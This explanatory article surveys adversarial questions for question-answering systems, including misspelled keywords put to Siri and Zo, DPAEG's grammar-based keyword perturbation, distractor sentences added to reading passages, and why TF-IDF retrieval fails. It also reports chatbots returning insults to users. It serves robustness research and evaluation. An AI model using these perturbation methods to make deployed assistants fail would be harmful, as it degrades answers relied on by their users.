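# Adversarial questions for question-answering systems: testing robustness by changing key words

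## What an adversarial question is and how systems use a question's words

An adversarial question is a slightly altered question that a person would answer as before but that a question-answering system gets wrong. A question-answering system is a program that responds to a question in ordinary language with an answer rather than a list of documents. Phone assistants, customer-service bots and chatbots are examples. Researchers write adversarial questions to find out how much a system's accuracy depends on a question's exact wording.

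In *Robustness Analysis on Natural Language Processing Based AI Q&A Robots*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2019) asked Apple's assistant Siri and Microsoft's chatbot Zo, "What is the density of gold?" Both answered correctly (19.3 grams per cubic centimetre). They were then asked, "What is the destiny of gold?" Siri found nothing, and Zo answered "The gold with the power".

Most people would assume "destiny" was a mistake and give the density. The example is imperfect, though, because the altered sentence is grammatical, and a literal-minded reader could say that Siri did nothing wrong by looking for gold's destiny and finding none. A misspelling that produces another correct word is called a real-word error. Such errors are borderline cases under the definition, which requires that the meaning and the answer stay the same for a person. Other edits clearly fall outside it. In *Small Edits, Shifting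 Decisions* (2026), which tests language models on altered French inputs, human reviewers reject any edit that deletes a negation, changes a number or makes the question inconsistent with its reference answer.

The survey *From text to multimodal* (Yigit and Amasyali, 2024) defines adversarial examples in question answering as maliciously formulated inputs whose changes are usually invisible to people. The idea comes from research on images, where a tester can add noise too faint to see. The definition doesn't fit questions very well, because people can see a misspelling even if they read past it, and ordinary typing produces the same errors without malice.

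The change made to a question is called a perturbation. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) write it as a function P that turns a question q into an altered question q′, while the answer choices, the correct answer and any supporting text stay the same. They alter 10%, 30% or 50% of a question's words, picked at random, and one result begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes". A person can still read this, but slowly. Much of the work on adversarial questions changes far fewer words and chooses them deliberately. A keyword is a word the answer depends on, and a tester can identify it from the question's grammar or from the model's behaviour. In the gold question, the keywords are "density" and "gold".

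The usual measure of how much a misspelling differs from the original word is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. "Play" becomes "pray" with one substitution, so the distance is 1. "Density" and "destiny" contain the same seven letters, but their distance is 3 because they differ in three positions and fewer edits can't turn one into the other. Some researchers also count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) lists it with the other three as a common way to model misspellings. If swaps aren't counted as single edits, the distance between "form" and "from" is 2.

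Edit distance doesn't measure meaning. "What" and "which" are 3 edits apart but often interchangeable, while "play" and "pray" are 1 edit apart and have different meanings. Edit distance also works better for alphabets than for other scripts. In Japanese and Chinese, many errors come from the software that converts typed sounds into characters, where one wrong choice can replace a whole word.

In a black-box test, the tester uses only the system's answers, not its internal workings. *DPAEG* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents an automatic way to generate test questions under this limit, which matters for commercial assistants because outsiders cannot inspect them. Researchers use the term "black-box" loosely, and some methods described this way also need the probability that the model assigns to each answer, which a phone assistant does not show its users.

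Scoring starts from the retained set, the questions that the system answered correctly before any change. The success rate is the share of these questions that the system gets wrong once they are altered, so a high rate indicates poor robustness. Suppose a system answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after the change it still answers 300 of those 400 correctly. The success rate is 100/400, or 25%. Counting wrong answers over all 1,000 would give about 70%, but most of those errors would have nothing to do with spelling, which is why Yuan and colleagues kept only correctly answered questions. However, this gives each system its own retained set, and a weak system's set may hold mostly easy questions, so the success rates of two systems are not strictly comparable.

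Which words are keywords depends partly on the system, because systems put a question's words to different uses.

### Looking the answer up in a knowledge base

A knowledge base, or knowledge graph, stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (gold, density, 19.3 g/cm³). DBpedia, Freebase and YAGO are large public ones. A system that answers from a knowledge base has to turn the question into a formal query, which it does in steps.

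It begins with entity linking, which matches a name in the question to the right entry. For the gold question, that is the entry for the metal, not the colour. Each entry in Freebase has its own code, which replaces the word "gold" after this step. Next, in relation matching, the system compares the rest of the question, "what is the density of", with the relations in the knowledge base and picks the closest. Yuan and colleagues describe one design in which neural networks do both comparisons, scoring the name against entries and the remaining pattern against relations. Then the system runs the query, which retrieves the object of any triple with that subject and relation.

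The query step is exact, so any error comes from the two matches before it. Changing one letter turns "gold" into "golf", which links to a sport that has no density, so the query returns nothing. "Glod" may not link to anything. Changing "density" to "destiny" leaves the link to gold intact but breaks the match to the relation, so the system either returns no answer or uses some other fact about gold. A system of this type could lose "what", "is" and "the" and still build the same query.

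Questions that need several facts in a chain require a longer pipeline. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, study one with four stages. After entity linking, the system cuts out the part of the graph around the linked entries. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links between entries, then looks for the answer in that part, and a language model words the reply. Different changes to the question affect different stages. Swapping a name affects entity linking. Replacing the relation phrase with a synonym, while leaving every name alone, affects how the neural network processes the question. Reversing the order in which the question mentions its facts affects which part of the graph the system cuts out, even though each name and the correct answer stay the same.

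### Searching for a passage and reading it

Open-domain question-answering systems answer questions on any subject, usually by searching a large body of text. Yuan and colleagues divide the work into processing the question, finding passages and extracting an answer. The system first turns the question into a search query made of keywords, here "density" and "gold", and predicts the type of answer, here a quantity. A retriever then fetches and ranks texts that match the query, and a reader extracts the answer from the best passages.

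A changed keyword causes errors early, when the system retrieves pages. If "destiny" brings back pages about fate or video games, the text passed to the reader probably won't contain the figure 19.3, so the reader can't find it. A changed question word can make the system look for the wrong kind of answer. "Who" and "how" have the same letters, and a system that mistakes "who" for "how" may look for a method instead of a person.

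Many systems also discard documents whose match with the question falls below a threshold. When every document falls below it, the system can either report that it found no answer or return the closest match anyway. Siri's reply about gold resembles the first outcome and Zo's the second, though the answers alone aren't enough to be sure.

Commercial assistants of that period often searched a database of stored questions with ready answers before doing any of this. They compared the keywords of the new question with those of every stored question and returned the best few matches. They turned to a knowledge base, a search engine or a follow-up question for the user only when all the matches were poor. A misspelled keyword lowers the score of the stored question that should have ranked first.

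Readers, too, have relied heavily on shared keywords. The evidence for this uses F1, which compares the words of the system's answer with those of the correct answer. Precision P is the share of the system's words that are correct, recall R is the share of the correct words that the system gave, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system returns "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Researchers average F1 over all questions and usually write it as a percentage.

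*TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, a pretrained language model, and the older BiDAF. Both were trained on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a stretch of the paragraph. The researchers edited only the sentence that contained the answer. When they removed the ordinary content words that it shared with the question, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, F1 fell by 16.71 points for BERT and 24.46 for BiDAF. When they instead kept little besides those shared words and the answer, F1 fell by only 1.81 points for BERT and rose by 4.28 for BiDAF. For example, a model asked in what city the Moscone Center is located could apparently find the answer in "Was located San Francisco".

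Shuffling the leftover words raised both scores further, but these figures are the best of several shufflings, so they probably overstate the effect. Removing shared names lowered scores much less, by about 4 points for BERT and 6 for BiDAF. Both models are from an earlier generation, but the result explains why a single misspelled noun could do so much harm, since a model that relies mainly on matching words can no longer match the misspelled one.

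### Answering from memory

A large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer the gold question without looking up an entry for "gold". It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a likely continuation one token at a time, using every word of the question for each token.

That makes the model more robust to some changes. "Dnesity" breaks into odd pieces, but the rest of the question still points to a physical property of a metal. "Destiny" is harder because it is a familiar word with its own associations, and the sentence around it still makes sense. The little evidence on this contrast supports it. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a new version of an Arabic-centred language model, reports that native speakers tried corrupted questions on an earlier version. That version recovered the intended question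 almost every time, except when one real word had replaced another. This result covers only one model and comes without an exact success rate. The developers also want the model to answer corrupted questions whose meaning is recoverable, but to ask the user about misspellings with more than one plausible correction when a guess could make the answer useless. That distinction seems right, since a question that people would need clarified is no longer a fair test of whether a system can answer it.

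Rare names are likely to be another weak point. Kumar and Mishra cite earlier evidence that language models fail on rare entities even without misspellings. When a name is garbled, a model has little information for working out the correct one if it rarely appeared in its training data.

Newer systems can still have this problem. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers leading open and commercial models, reports that changes that keep the meaning can lower scores on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21% in the worst case. These changes go well beyond misspelled keywords. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots from November 2025 in which the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models of the day gave wrong answers to small variations on the question of how many Rs "strawberry" contains. Those are a few hand-picked attempts. They also ask about the letters themselves,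 so changing a letter can change the correct answer, in which case the altered question is not adversarial in the sense used here.

Many assistants now combine these designs by having a language model read what a search engine or a knowledge base returns. A changed word can then cause errors in the search, the reading, or both.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

A system is over-sensitive if it changes its answer when a question is reworded but keeps the same meaning. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) summarises a 2018 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for finding such cases. For each question that the model answers correctly, a program generates paraphrases until the answer changes or the paraphrase drifts too far from the original meaning. The program then turns the paraphrases that changed the answer into general rules, such as replacing "what" before a noun with "which", so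 that "What city" becomes "Which city". A person then picks out the rules that expose real bugs.

Over-stability is the opposite fault, in which a system gives the same answer even though the meaning of the question has changed. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested a system that answers questions about photographs. It correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", but gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were.

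Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, found the same fault in a BERT model trained to detect when a passage holds no answer. Given a passage on Florida's colonial history, the model predicted with 98% confidence that Fort Caroline became San Mateo after a Spanish attack. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model's confidence in San Mateo rose to 99%. They then searched systematically for such questions, counting only those that raised the probability of the original answer. Swapping ordinary words for others of the same grammatical type worked on more than 60% of questions with a very small search and on up to 95% with a larger one.

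Those success rates overstate the fault. When the team inspected 100 successful cases, only 51% of the word swaps had produced a sound question that needed a different answer. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense or still had the old answer. Swapping names succeeded less often, but 84% of the questions were sound, so the fault was real.

An adversarial question, as defined above, tests for over-sensitivity. A system that gave the same answer after every small change would pass this test but fail one for over-stability, the opposite fault. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) separates edits that should change a reply from those that should not. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading test, has a separate set of questions for each fault. Its over-sensitivity questions are paraphrases checked by crowd workers, with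 the passage and answer unchanged. For over-stability, annotators look in the passage for names of the same type as the answer and write a new question with a new answer.

### Changing the passage instead of the question

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes the best-known early attack on question answering, which added one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph and left the question unchanged. A program built the added sentence from the question. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", picked a false answer from a fixed list, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The program then tested the remaining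 sentences on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. When the researchers tried strings of words with no grammar on four of those models, the average dropped to about 7%. People's scores fell much less, from 92.6 to 79.5 when the experimenters counted the worst of several sentences for each question, and only to 89.2 with one sentence picked at random. A manual check of 100 of one model's failures turned up only one doubtful sentence.

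The models were over-stable, meaning they could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares its words. Mudrakarta and colleagues later found that these attacks, which leave the question unchanged, were 50% more likely to succeed when the added sentence included the question nouns the model relied on most.

Cao and colleagues combined both tricks in one attack. They replaced the shared keywords in the true answer sentence with synonyms, then added a false sentence that kept the original keywords but changed the names and the answer. On SQuAD, BERT's F1 fell from 88.23 to 50.87, and that of SpanBERT, a larger relative, fell from 94.00 to 65.50. On another test, which used longer news articles, BERT lost only about 12 points. Human judges found the correct answer intact in only about 79% of a sample of the altered passages, so some of the drop is due to flaws in the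 passages rather than in the models. The same experiments also tested Jia and Liang's sentences, on which BERT scored 64.58 and SpanBERT 79.77. The samples differ from those used in 2017, so the comparison is rough, but these later models seem to have done much better against the older attack than the 2017 models did.

Cao and colleagues deliberately left the question unchanged because it is short and simple in structure, and an edit can easily change its meaning. Anyone who does alter questions has to show that the meaning stayed the same. However, Kumar and Mishra point out that altering a question requires only the ability to submit one, whereas attacking the stored text or the knowledge base requires permission to write to it, which is a strong and often unrealistic assumption.

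## Misspelled and offensive questions put to commercial assistants, 2019

The question about the density of gold comes from a study that Yuan and colleagues presented at a conference in Nanjing in August 2019. They tested how commercial assistants handle typing errors and bad language, which any public service has to cope with. Only the typing-error test deals with adversarial questions, since each altered question came from one with a known answer, and it is also the only part with figures.

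### The typing-error test

Yuan and colleagues took their questions from three public collections. WebQuestionsSP contains 4,737 questions, each with a formal version that a program can run against a knowledge base. CuratedTREC contains 2,180 questions from the 1999 to 2002 rounds of TREC, a series of contests for search systems. WikiMovies-10k contains 10,000 questions about films.

The team put these questions to Siri and Zo and altered the ones retained for each assistant. They either replaced one or more letters of a word at random or swapped a word for one with a similar spelling, such as "destiny" for "density".

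| Question set | Assistant | Correct before the change (all questions) | Correct after the change (retained set) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | Siri | 20.61% | 36.57% | 63.43% |
| WebQuestionsSP | Zo | 26.24% | 73.66% | 26.34% |
| CuratedTREC | Siri | 22.68% | 42.62% | 57.38% |
| CuratedTREC | Zo | 35.23% | 68.89% | 31.11% |
| WikiMovies-10k | Siri | 10.57% | 35.33% | 64.67% |
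| WikiMovies-10k | Zo | 13.72% | 69.21% | 30.79% |

Siri's scores on WebQuestionsSP, 20.61% before the misspellings and 36.57% after, are shares of different totals, so the increase does not show that misspellings helped. Siri's accuracy on its retained set was 100% before the change, so a fall to 36.57% means an attack success rate of about 63% (the original tables give only the accuracies).

Yuan and colleagues conclude that Siri is less robust than Zo. Each assistant was tested on altered versions of the questions it had originally answered, so the two sets differed, which weakens the comparison but may not invalidate it. On WebQuestionsSP, Siri failed about 619 of about 976 questions, and Zo failed about 327 of about 1,243. If Zo had originally answered more than about 70% of Siri's questions, then Siri must have failed more of the shared questions than Zo did, regardless of which questions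 each failed. This assumes that both assistants received the same altered versions, but the study reports neither whether they did nor how many questions the sets shared. Testing both on the questions that both had answered would have settled the matter.

Yuan and colleagues also don't report how many letters they changed, how they chose which word to alter, or how many of the altered questions came from each method. *DPAEG*, the same group's later method, picks keywords deliberately. The choice of word probably matters a good deal. *Adv-BERT* (2020), which studies typing errors in the input to the language model BERT, reports that errors in informative words affect the model more, while people are better at recognising errors in frequent, less informative words. Misspelling a keyword may therefore be the change most likely to make a system fail, but it may also make the question harder for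 a person to understand.

The study also does not report asking an assistant the same unaltered question twice as a control. Some systems answer the same question differently on different days. *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the extreme case of an automated research system that answered about 18% of a set of difficult questions correctly in a single run but only 6% correctly in all three runs. Siri in 2019 was surely more consistent, but a few of its failures might have happened without any change to the question.

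### Why the assistants answered so few questions to begin with

Siri's 11% to 23% looks odd next to its result in another test from the same month. MacRumors' *Siri Answers 83% of Questions Correctly in Test* (2019) reports that Gene Munster of Loup Ventures asked three assistants on smartphones 800 questions each. Siri answered 83% correctly, Alexa 79.8% and Google Assistant 92.9%.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. *Schema2QA* (2020) compares commercial assistants on two sets of questions about restaurants. The writers of one set had first seen the properties listed in a database, while the writers of the other asked whatever they liked. The assistants did much better on the freely chosen questions, and *Schema2QA* attributes this to companies tuning their products for popular requests. A well-tuned assistant can answer a popular request correctly even if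 it understands only part of it.

The success rates from 2019 describe only the minority of questions in three research collections that Siri and Zo could answer. They could overstate the harm that typing errors did to everyday requests, because an assistant that recognises a popular question from a few of its words might also recognise it with one word misspelled.

### Whether the altered question keeps its answer

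Yuan and colleagues print three altered questions with the replies. Besides the one about gold, they changed "Who does allen iverson play for now 2010?" to "Who does allen iverson pray for now 2010?" and "What did ryan dunn died from?" to "What did ryan dunn diked from?" (The grammatical errors in the originals come from the collection.)

"Pray" (1 edit) is a smaller change than "destiny" (3 edits), but it damages the meaning more. Metals don't ordinarily have destinies, so a reader can tell that something is wrong and look for the right word. Basketball players can pray for people, though. A reader who knows that Iverson was a player will probably still guess "play", helped by the odd "now 2010", but someone who has never heard of him could take the question literally. The old answer, the Philadelphia 76ers, would then be wrong, and an assistant that gave it would be over-stable.

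Siri answered the "pray" question by saying that Iverson played for the Denver Nuggets, Detroit Pistons, Memphis Grizzlies and Philadelphia 76ers between 1996 and 2009. It evidently handled the wrong verb, and its list includes the right team, but Yuan and colleagues present the answer as a failure. That is defensible because the question asks for one team at one time, but it shows how much a success rate depends on how answers are marked. Siri returned web search results for the question about Ryan Dunn, who died in a traffic collision, and they counted this as a failure too.

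Doran and Dahl (2024), in *It's Not Under the Lamppost*, use a more lenient scheme. They count a reply as essentially correct if it is "inferrable", meaning the user can easily work out the answer from it, or "findable", meaning it offers several alternatives of which at least one is correct. On their scale Siri would get credit for the Iverson reply, and for the Dunn reply if a search result gave the cause of death. Three examples can't show how much the totals would change. However, strict marking is harder on an assistant that often falls back on search results, which may explain part of the gap between Siri and Zo.

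The study reports no check of whether the altered questions as a whole kept their meaning. Later work on Alexa suggests that this is a serious omission. In *Help Them Understand*, Guglielmi, Rosa and colleagues (2023) generated 14,898 rewordings of spoken commands with three automatic methods and had people judge them. Only about 59% of the rewordings from ChatGPT kept the meaning of the command, against 45% and 21% for two methods that replace words with synonyms. These percentages don't carry over to misspellings, but swapping in a similarly spelled word ignores meaning, so there is little reason to expect it to do better than synonyms.

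### Spelling correction as a defence

Yuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should check the spelling of a question when it can't find a correct answer, suggest a correction and search again once the user confirms it. They did not build or test this. It would probably help with many of the random letter changes, since a checker can easily match a non-word like "densjty" to the original word.

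A basic spelling checker flags only words that are missing from its dictionary. "Destiny" and "pray" are both in the dictionary, so the checker would pass both questions. "Diked" is also a word, though a rare one, so a checker with a large enough dictionary would pass all three printed examples.

The timing is also a problem, because the proposal has the assistant run the check after a failed search, and an assistant can't always detect that it has failed. Siri's search for the "destiny of gold" returned nothing, which could have triggered the check, but Zo had produced what counted as a finished answer.

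Catching real-word errors requires a checker that uses context. It compares each word of the question with similarly spelled words and estimates which best fits the sentence. "Density of gold" is a far more common phrase than "destiny of gold", so the checker would favour "density" if it were among the candidates. But the two words are three edits apart, so a checker limited to one or two edits would never consider it. Widening the search adds many more candidates, and with them more chances to change a word that was right. For example, the checker could change "prays for" to "plays for" in a question about a religious order.

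Asking the user to confirm limits this damage, and this part of the proposal is still sound. The developers of Jais 3 reached a similar position on ambiguous misspellings years later. Confirming adds a turn to the conversation, which users will tolerate only if it doesn't happen often.

### Insults and irrelevant replies

Yuan and colleagues ran the bad-language tests on five other commercial systems, which they did not name. These tests had no original question, no correct answer and no retained set, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate and are better read as a few bug reports.

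One of the five involved no bad language. The testers gave a railway system the number of a suspended train and asked when it would run again. The system asked for the number it had just been given and, after receiving it again, could not find any information. Yuan and colleagues blame incomplete slots, the blanks in a template that a system fills from the user's words, such as the train number in a timetable request. They also write that the system lacks guiding questions, which an assistant asks to clarify a request, but asking for the train number looks like one. Their criticism that the system ignored what the user had just said is more convincing.

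The other four received insults or vulgar words, in some cases repeatedly and in several languages:

- One repeated a vulgar word in a meaningless sentence and then, when insulted, insulted the user back.
- One took an insult in Korean and put the offensive word into a stock question about what problem the customer was having.
- One translated the insult into Chinese. After its developers had fixed this, it answered with cheerful greetings, a row of full stops and voice clips, and in a third round it displayed a system error.
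- One asked what the user was dissatisfied with, then offered help with linking a phone to an account, and finally apologised that it was still learning.

Yuan and colleagues attribute these replies to two main faults. The systems that repeated or returned the insult had no adequate filter for offensive words in either the question or the answer, and a filter written for one language doesn't catch offensive words in another. They attribute the irrelevant replies to poor matching and to low thresholds, which let a system accept a poor match, so a user who types an insult could get help with linking a phone.

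These explanations are plausible, but they are guesses, because the testers saw only the replies. Doran and Dahl also tested from outside and accept that they therefore could not determine the causes of errors. An off-topic reply to an insult could be deliberate. Cercas Curry and Rieser's *#MeToo* (2018) studied how conversational systems respond to bullying and sexual harassment and found that the commercial ones mainly avoided answering. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) summarises later work in which avoidance worked best at keeping users from offending again. By that measure, a cheerful greeting may be a good reply. The offer to link a phone looks more like a matching error than a tactic, and returning an insult is a failure.

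The system error is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues call it denial of service, a term for attacks that make a system unavailable, but they saw one error message after one insult. They don't report asking a polite question at the same time to check whether the service was down for another reason. Even if the insult caused the error, the only user known to have lost service was the one who typed the insult.

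Offensive input is common enough to be worth testing. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) reports abuse in about 5% of a collection drawn from 600,000 customer conversations, and cites earlier estimates of 11% and 30%. The researchers condensed the abuse they found into 109 typical remarks and put them to Alexa, Siri, Google Home and Cortana, among others. This sample is far broader than the few phrases Yuan and colleagues tested.

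Yuan and colleagues believed their work was the first on the robustness and security of question-answering robots, but two related studies had come out a year earlier. One was Cercas Curry and Rieser's harassment study. The other was *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018), in which meaningless sounds such as "shay yooble" activated the assistant as if someone had said "Hey Google". The typing-error test on Siri and Zo is more likely to have been new.

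### Filters and explainable models

Two more of the proposed countermeasures concern offensive words, and Yuan and colleagues are pessimistic about both. Developers can write rules that describe offensive words, but users can get round them with small changes, and the rules also catch innocent words. Developers can instead compare the user's words with a dictionary of offensive terms and accept near matches (fuzzy matching). This catches some disguised spellings but causes more false alarms. "Shirt", for example, is one edit away from a common swear word, so a clothing shop's assistant could flag harmless questions.

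The remaining proposal is that developers should use explainable models, such as linear models and decision trees, so that they can trace a wrong answer to its cause and repair it. This would make faults easier to find but wouldn't prevent them. A simple model that matches keywords would also miss "destiny", although its developers would know why. Developers can retrain a deep neural network on the questions it got wrong without knowing why it got them wrong, so Yuan and colleagues go too far in claiming that errors in such networks cannot be fixed because no one can find the reasons for them. Li and colleagues retrained one research system in this way, using altered questions that their own tests had generated. The share of new questions that the system answered correctly in all three runs rose by up to 9.13 percentage points.

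### What happened after 2019

Nobody can repeat the Zo half of the experiment because Microsoft has shut the chatbot down. Microsoft released Zo on a single messaging app in December 2016. That March, it had shut down an earlier chatbot, Tay, after users' racist conversations led Tay to talk in the same way (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft began withdrawing Zo in March 2019 and closed the last version on 7 September, two weeks after the Nanjing conference. The paper appeared in print on 28 October.

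Published repeats of the spelling test on consumer assistants are hard to find. The closest later tests changed the wording instead. In 17 online workshops over about 18 months, Doran and Dahl had volunteers try questions on Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Cortana and others. They later put the same questions to ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini). The collection has 845 questions and remarks, 110 of which tease or insult the assistant. On questions that tested grammar and reasoning, the older assistants gave about as many wrong answers as correct ones, while ChatGPT and Bard answered correctly nearly twice as often.

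Some of the failures depended on a single word. Some systems gave different results for "Is this Monday or Tuesday" and "is it Monday or Tuesday". In an example of over-stability, one system correctly compared a quart with a litre, but when asked whether a quart or a mile was bigger, it replied that a litre was slightly bigger than a quart. Volunteers chose the questions freely and the published results don't identify the systems, so the study has no success rate to compare with Siri's 63%.

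Guglielmi and colleagues came closer to a systematic test and, unlike Yuan and colleagues, tried a remedy. They used 40 Alexa skills, which are small apps that other developers write for the assistant. Each skill lists example phrases for every action, and they tested whether a reworded command still triggered the right action. They found that 27.4% of ChatGPT's rewordings exposed a fault.

The team then added rewordings to the lists of example phrases. Adding only those that had exposed faults was not always enough. Adding all the valid ones made all but one test pass, but this proves little, since the tests used the same phrases. For a fairer trial, the team held back some of the rewordings and tested the skills on those. Most skills still failed less often, so the remedy helped with phrases that the developers had not listed.

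## DPAEG: choosing keywords from sentence grammar and misspelling them

In 2020, Xue and colleagues, the group behind the Siri and Zo test, published DPAEG, short for "dependency parse-based adversarial examples generation". The program analyses the grammar of a question to find its keywords, then misspells them or replaces them with words of similar spelling. Yigit and Amasyali class DPAEG as a rule-based method, meaning that it edits questions by fixed rules rather than using a trained neural network to write new ones.

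### From one question to many altered ones

The first step is dependency parsing, a standard way of describing a sentence's grammar. A parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link, for example as subject or object. One word, usually the main verb, depends on no other word and is the root of the sentence.

In the question "Who invented the telescope?", the root is "invented". "Who" depends on it as its subject and "telescope" as its object, while "the" depends on "telescope". A simple rule, used here in place of the algorithm that Xue and colleagues devised, keeps the root and its object, so the keywords are "invented" and "telescope".

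A rule that works on most questions has to be more complicated than keeping the main verb and its object. In "What is the density of gold?", the simpler rule would keep "is", which carries almost no information. It would miss both keywords, because "density" is the subject and "gold" depends on "density".

Next, the program alters the keywords and puts each altered word back into the question. Four possible results for the telescope question are:

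| Altered question | Change | Edit distance | Would a person still give the old answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invented the telesope? | One letter dropped | 1 | Yes |
| Who invneted the telescope? | Neighbouring letters swapped | 2 (1 if a swap counts as one edit) | Yes |
| Who inverted the telescope? | Word of similar spelling | 1 | Probably |
| Who invented the periscope? | Word of similar spelling | 3 | No |

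"Periscope" is as far from "telescope" in spelling as "destiny" is from "density", but replacing "telescope" with "periscope" produces a sensible question about something else. A tester who marked replies against the original answer would count a correct reply about the periscope as a failure.

Producing many questions is easy. If swapping two adjacent letters counts as one edit, "telescope" has 493 one-edit misspellings: 9 deletions, 8 swaps, 225 substitutions and 251 insertions. "Invented" has 441. Misspelling both words gives more than 217,000 versions of a four-word question. Most of these would be poor tests of everyday use, since people hit some wrong keys far more often than others.

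The last step is to put the altered questions to a system and compare its answers with the correct ones. Because DPAEG is a black-box method, a tester can give every system the same altered questions. This would help avoid the main weakness of the comparison between Siri and Zo.

The drawback is that each question has to be tested on a system to find out whether the system will get it wrong. Xue and colleagues write in their abstract that question-answering systems cannot answer the altered questions correctly, but a method that makes questions without consulting the system cannot guarantee this. Their claim of a high success rate is more plausible.

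### Why a misspelled keyword misleads a word-matching search

One of the two systems they tested was DrQA, which Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) built to answer questions from Wikipedia alone and described in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*. It uses the text of about 5.08 million English articles from December 2016. For each question, a retriever picks five articles and a reader extracts a short stretch of text from them as the answer. Because DrQA is open source, it is possible to see why a misspelling would cause trouble.

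The retriever uses no machine learning. It looks for articles that share words with the question and weights those words by TF-IDF. Term frequency (TF) is how often a word occurs in an article, and inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that occur in fewer articles. *Putting Question-Answering Systems into Practice* (2018), which describes a similar retriever, credits this weighting to Karen Spärck Jones's 1972 work.

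A simple formula for the second part is ln(N/df), where N is the number of articles in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. With N = 5,000,000, a word that occurs in 20,000 articles has a weight of ln(250), or 5.5. A word in 1,000,000 articles has a weight of 1.6, and a word in every article has a weight of 0.

Suppose that "telescope" occurs in 20,000 articles, for a weight of 5.5, and "invented" in 100,000, for a weight of 3.9. (These counts are made up.) The retriever represents the question and each article as lists of weighted words. For each word they share, it multiplies the word's weight in the question by its weight in the article, so the word's rarity counts twice. It then adds up the results. In an article that contains each word once, "telescope" contributes about 30 points (5.5 × 5.5) and "invented" about 15, while "who" and "the" add only small amounts.

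Dropping a letter from "telescope" therefore removes about two-thirds of the article's score. The retriever is left with "invented", which matches 100,000 articles on many subjects. Misspelling "invented" removes only a third, and articles about telescopes still rank highest. One of them very probably names the inventor, although the reader would have to find the name without the verb.

Replacing a keyword with another real word can do more harm than misspelling it as a non-word. In the gold question, "destiny" removes the evidence for pages about density and adds evidence for pages about destiny, which may be just as strong. A non-word usually only removes evidence, but it can add some if the same misspelling appears in Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues counted about 9 million distinct word forms in their copy of Wikipedia, and some of those are surely misspellings. If "telesope" occurred in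 three articles, its weight would be ln(5,000,000/3), or 14.3, and those articles would probably rank at the top, though they might still be about telescopes.

DrQA also matches pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams), so misspelling a word breaks the pairs that contain it too. Chen and colleagues measured the share of questions for which the text of the correct answer appeared in the five articles. Matching pairs raised this share from 54.4% to 70.3% on the film questions of WikiMovies, but changed it by less than 2 percentage points on three other collections. Pairs probably help more with films because many film titles consist of common words in a particular order. A misspelling inside a title could therefore be especially damaging.

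To save memory, the retriever assigns every word and word pair to one of about 16.8 million numbered slots, and unrelated words can share a slot. A misspelling that occurs nowhere in Wikipedia still gets a slot, so it may match articles that have nothing to do with the question.

Even if the system retrieves the right article, the misspelling can still cause errors in the reader, a neural network. For each word in a paragraph, the reader receives three yes-or-no signals showing whether the word also occurs in the question as written, in lower case or in its dictionary form. Chen and colleagues found these signals extremely helpful. If the question contains "telesope" instead of "telescope", all three signals for "telescope" are "no". The reader also compares words by meaning, so "car" can partly match "vehicle". For this it uses lists of numbers learned from how words occur in a huge collection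 of web text, and a rare misspelling may have no useful list.

The reader then returns the best-scoring stretch of text, however poor it is. When a search fails, DrQA is therefore likely to give a wrong answer instead of reporting that it found nothing, much as Zo gave an answer about gold's destiny.

### Results on DrQA and Google Assistant

Xue and colleagues report a high success rate on both DrQA and Google Assistant. Their abstract gives no figures for the rates or the number of questions, and no comparison with other ways of choosing words.

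Facebook Research's *DrQA*, the public release of the code, includes scores for the whole system on correctly spelled questions. These scores count an answer only if it matches the reference answer exactly, and they range from 18.5% on WebQuestions to 36.9% on WikiMovies. DrQA answered only about 376 of the 2,032 WebQuestions test questions correctly, so a retained set from this collection would leave out more than four-fifths of the questions.

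The search step does not account for most of these errors. On WebQuestions, the correct answer's text appeared in the five retrieved articles 75% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates how well the search worked, since a short answer such as "32" can occur in a long article by chance. Still, the reader must often have received the right text and selected something else. Even on some questions that DrQA got right, a wrong answer may have scored nearly as high, so losing a little evidence could change the result. A high success rate on DrQA is therefore not very surprising.

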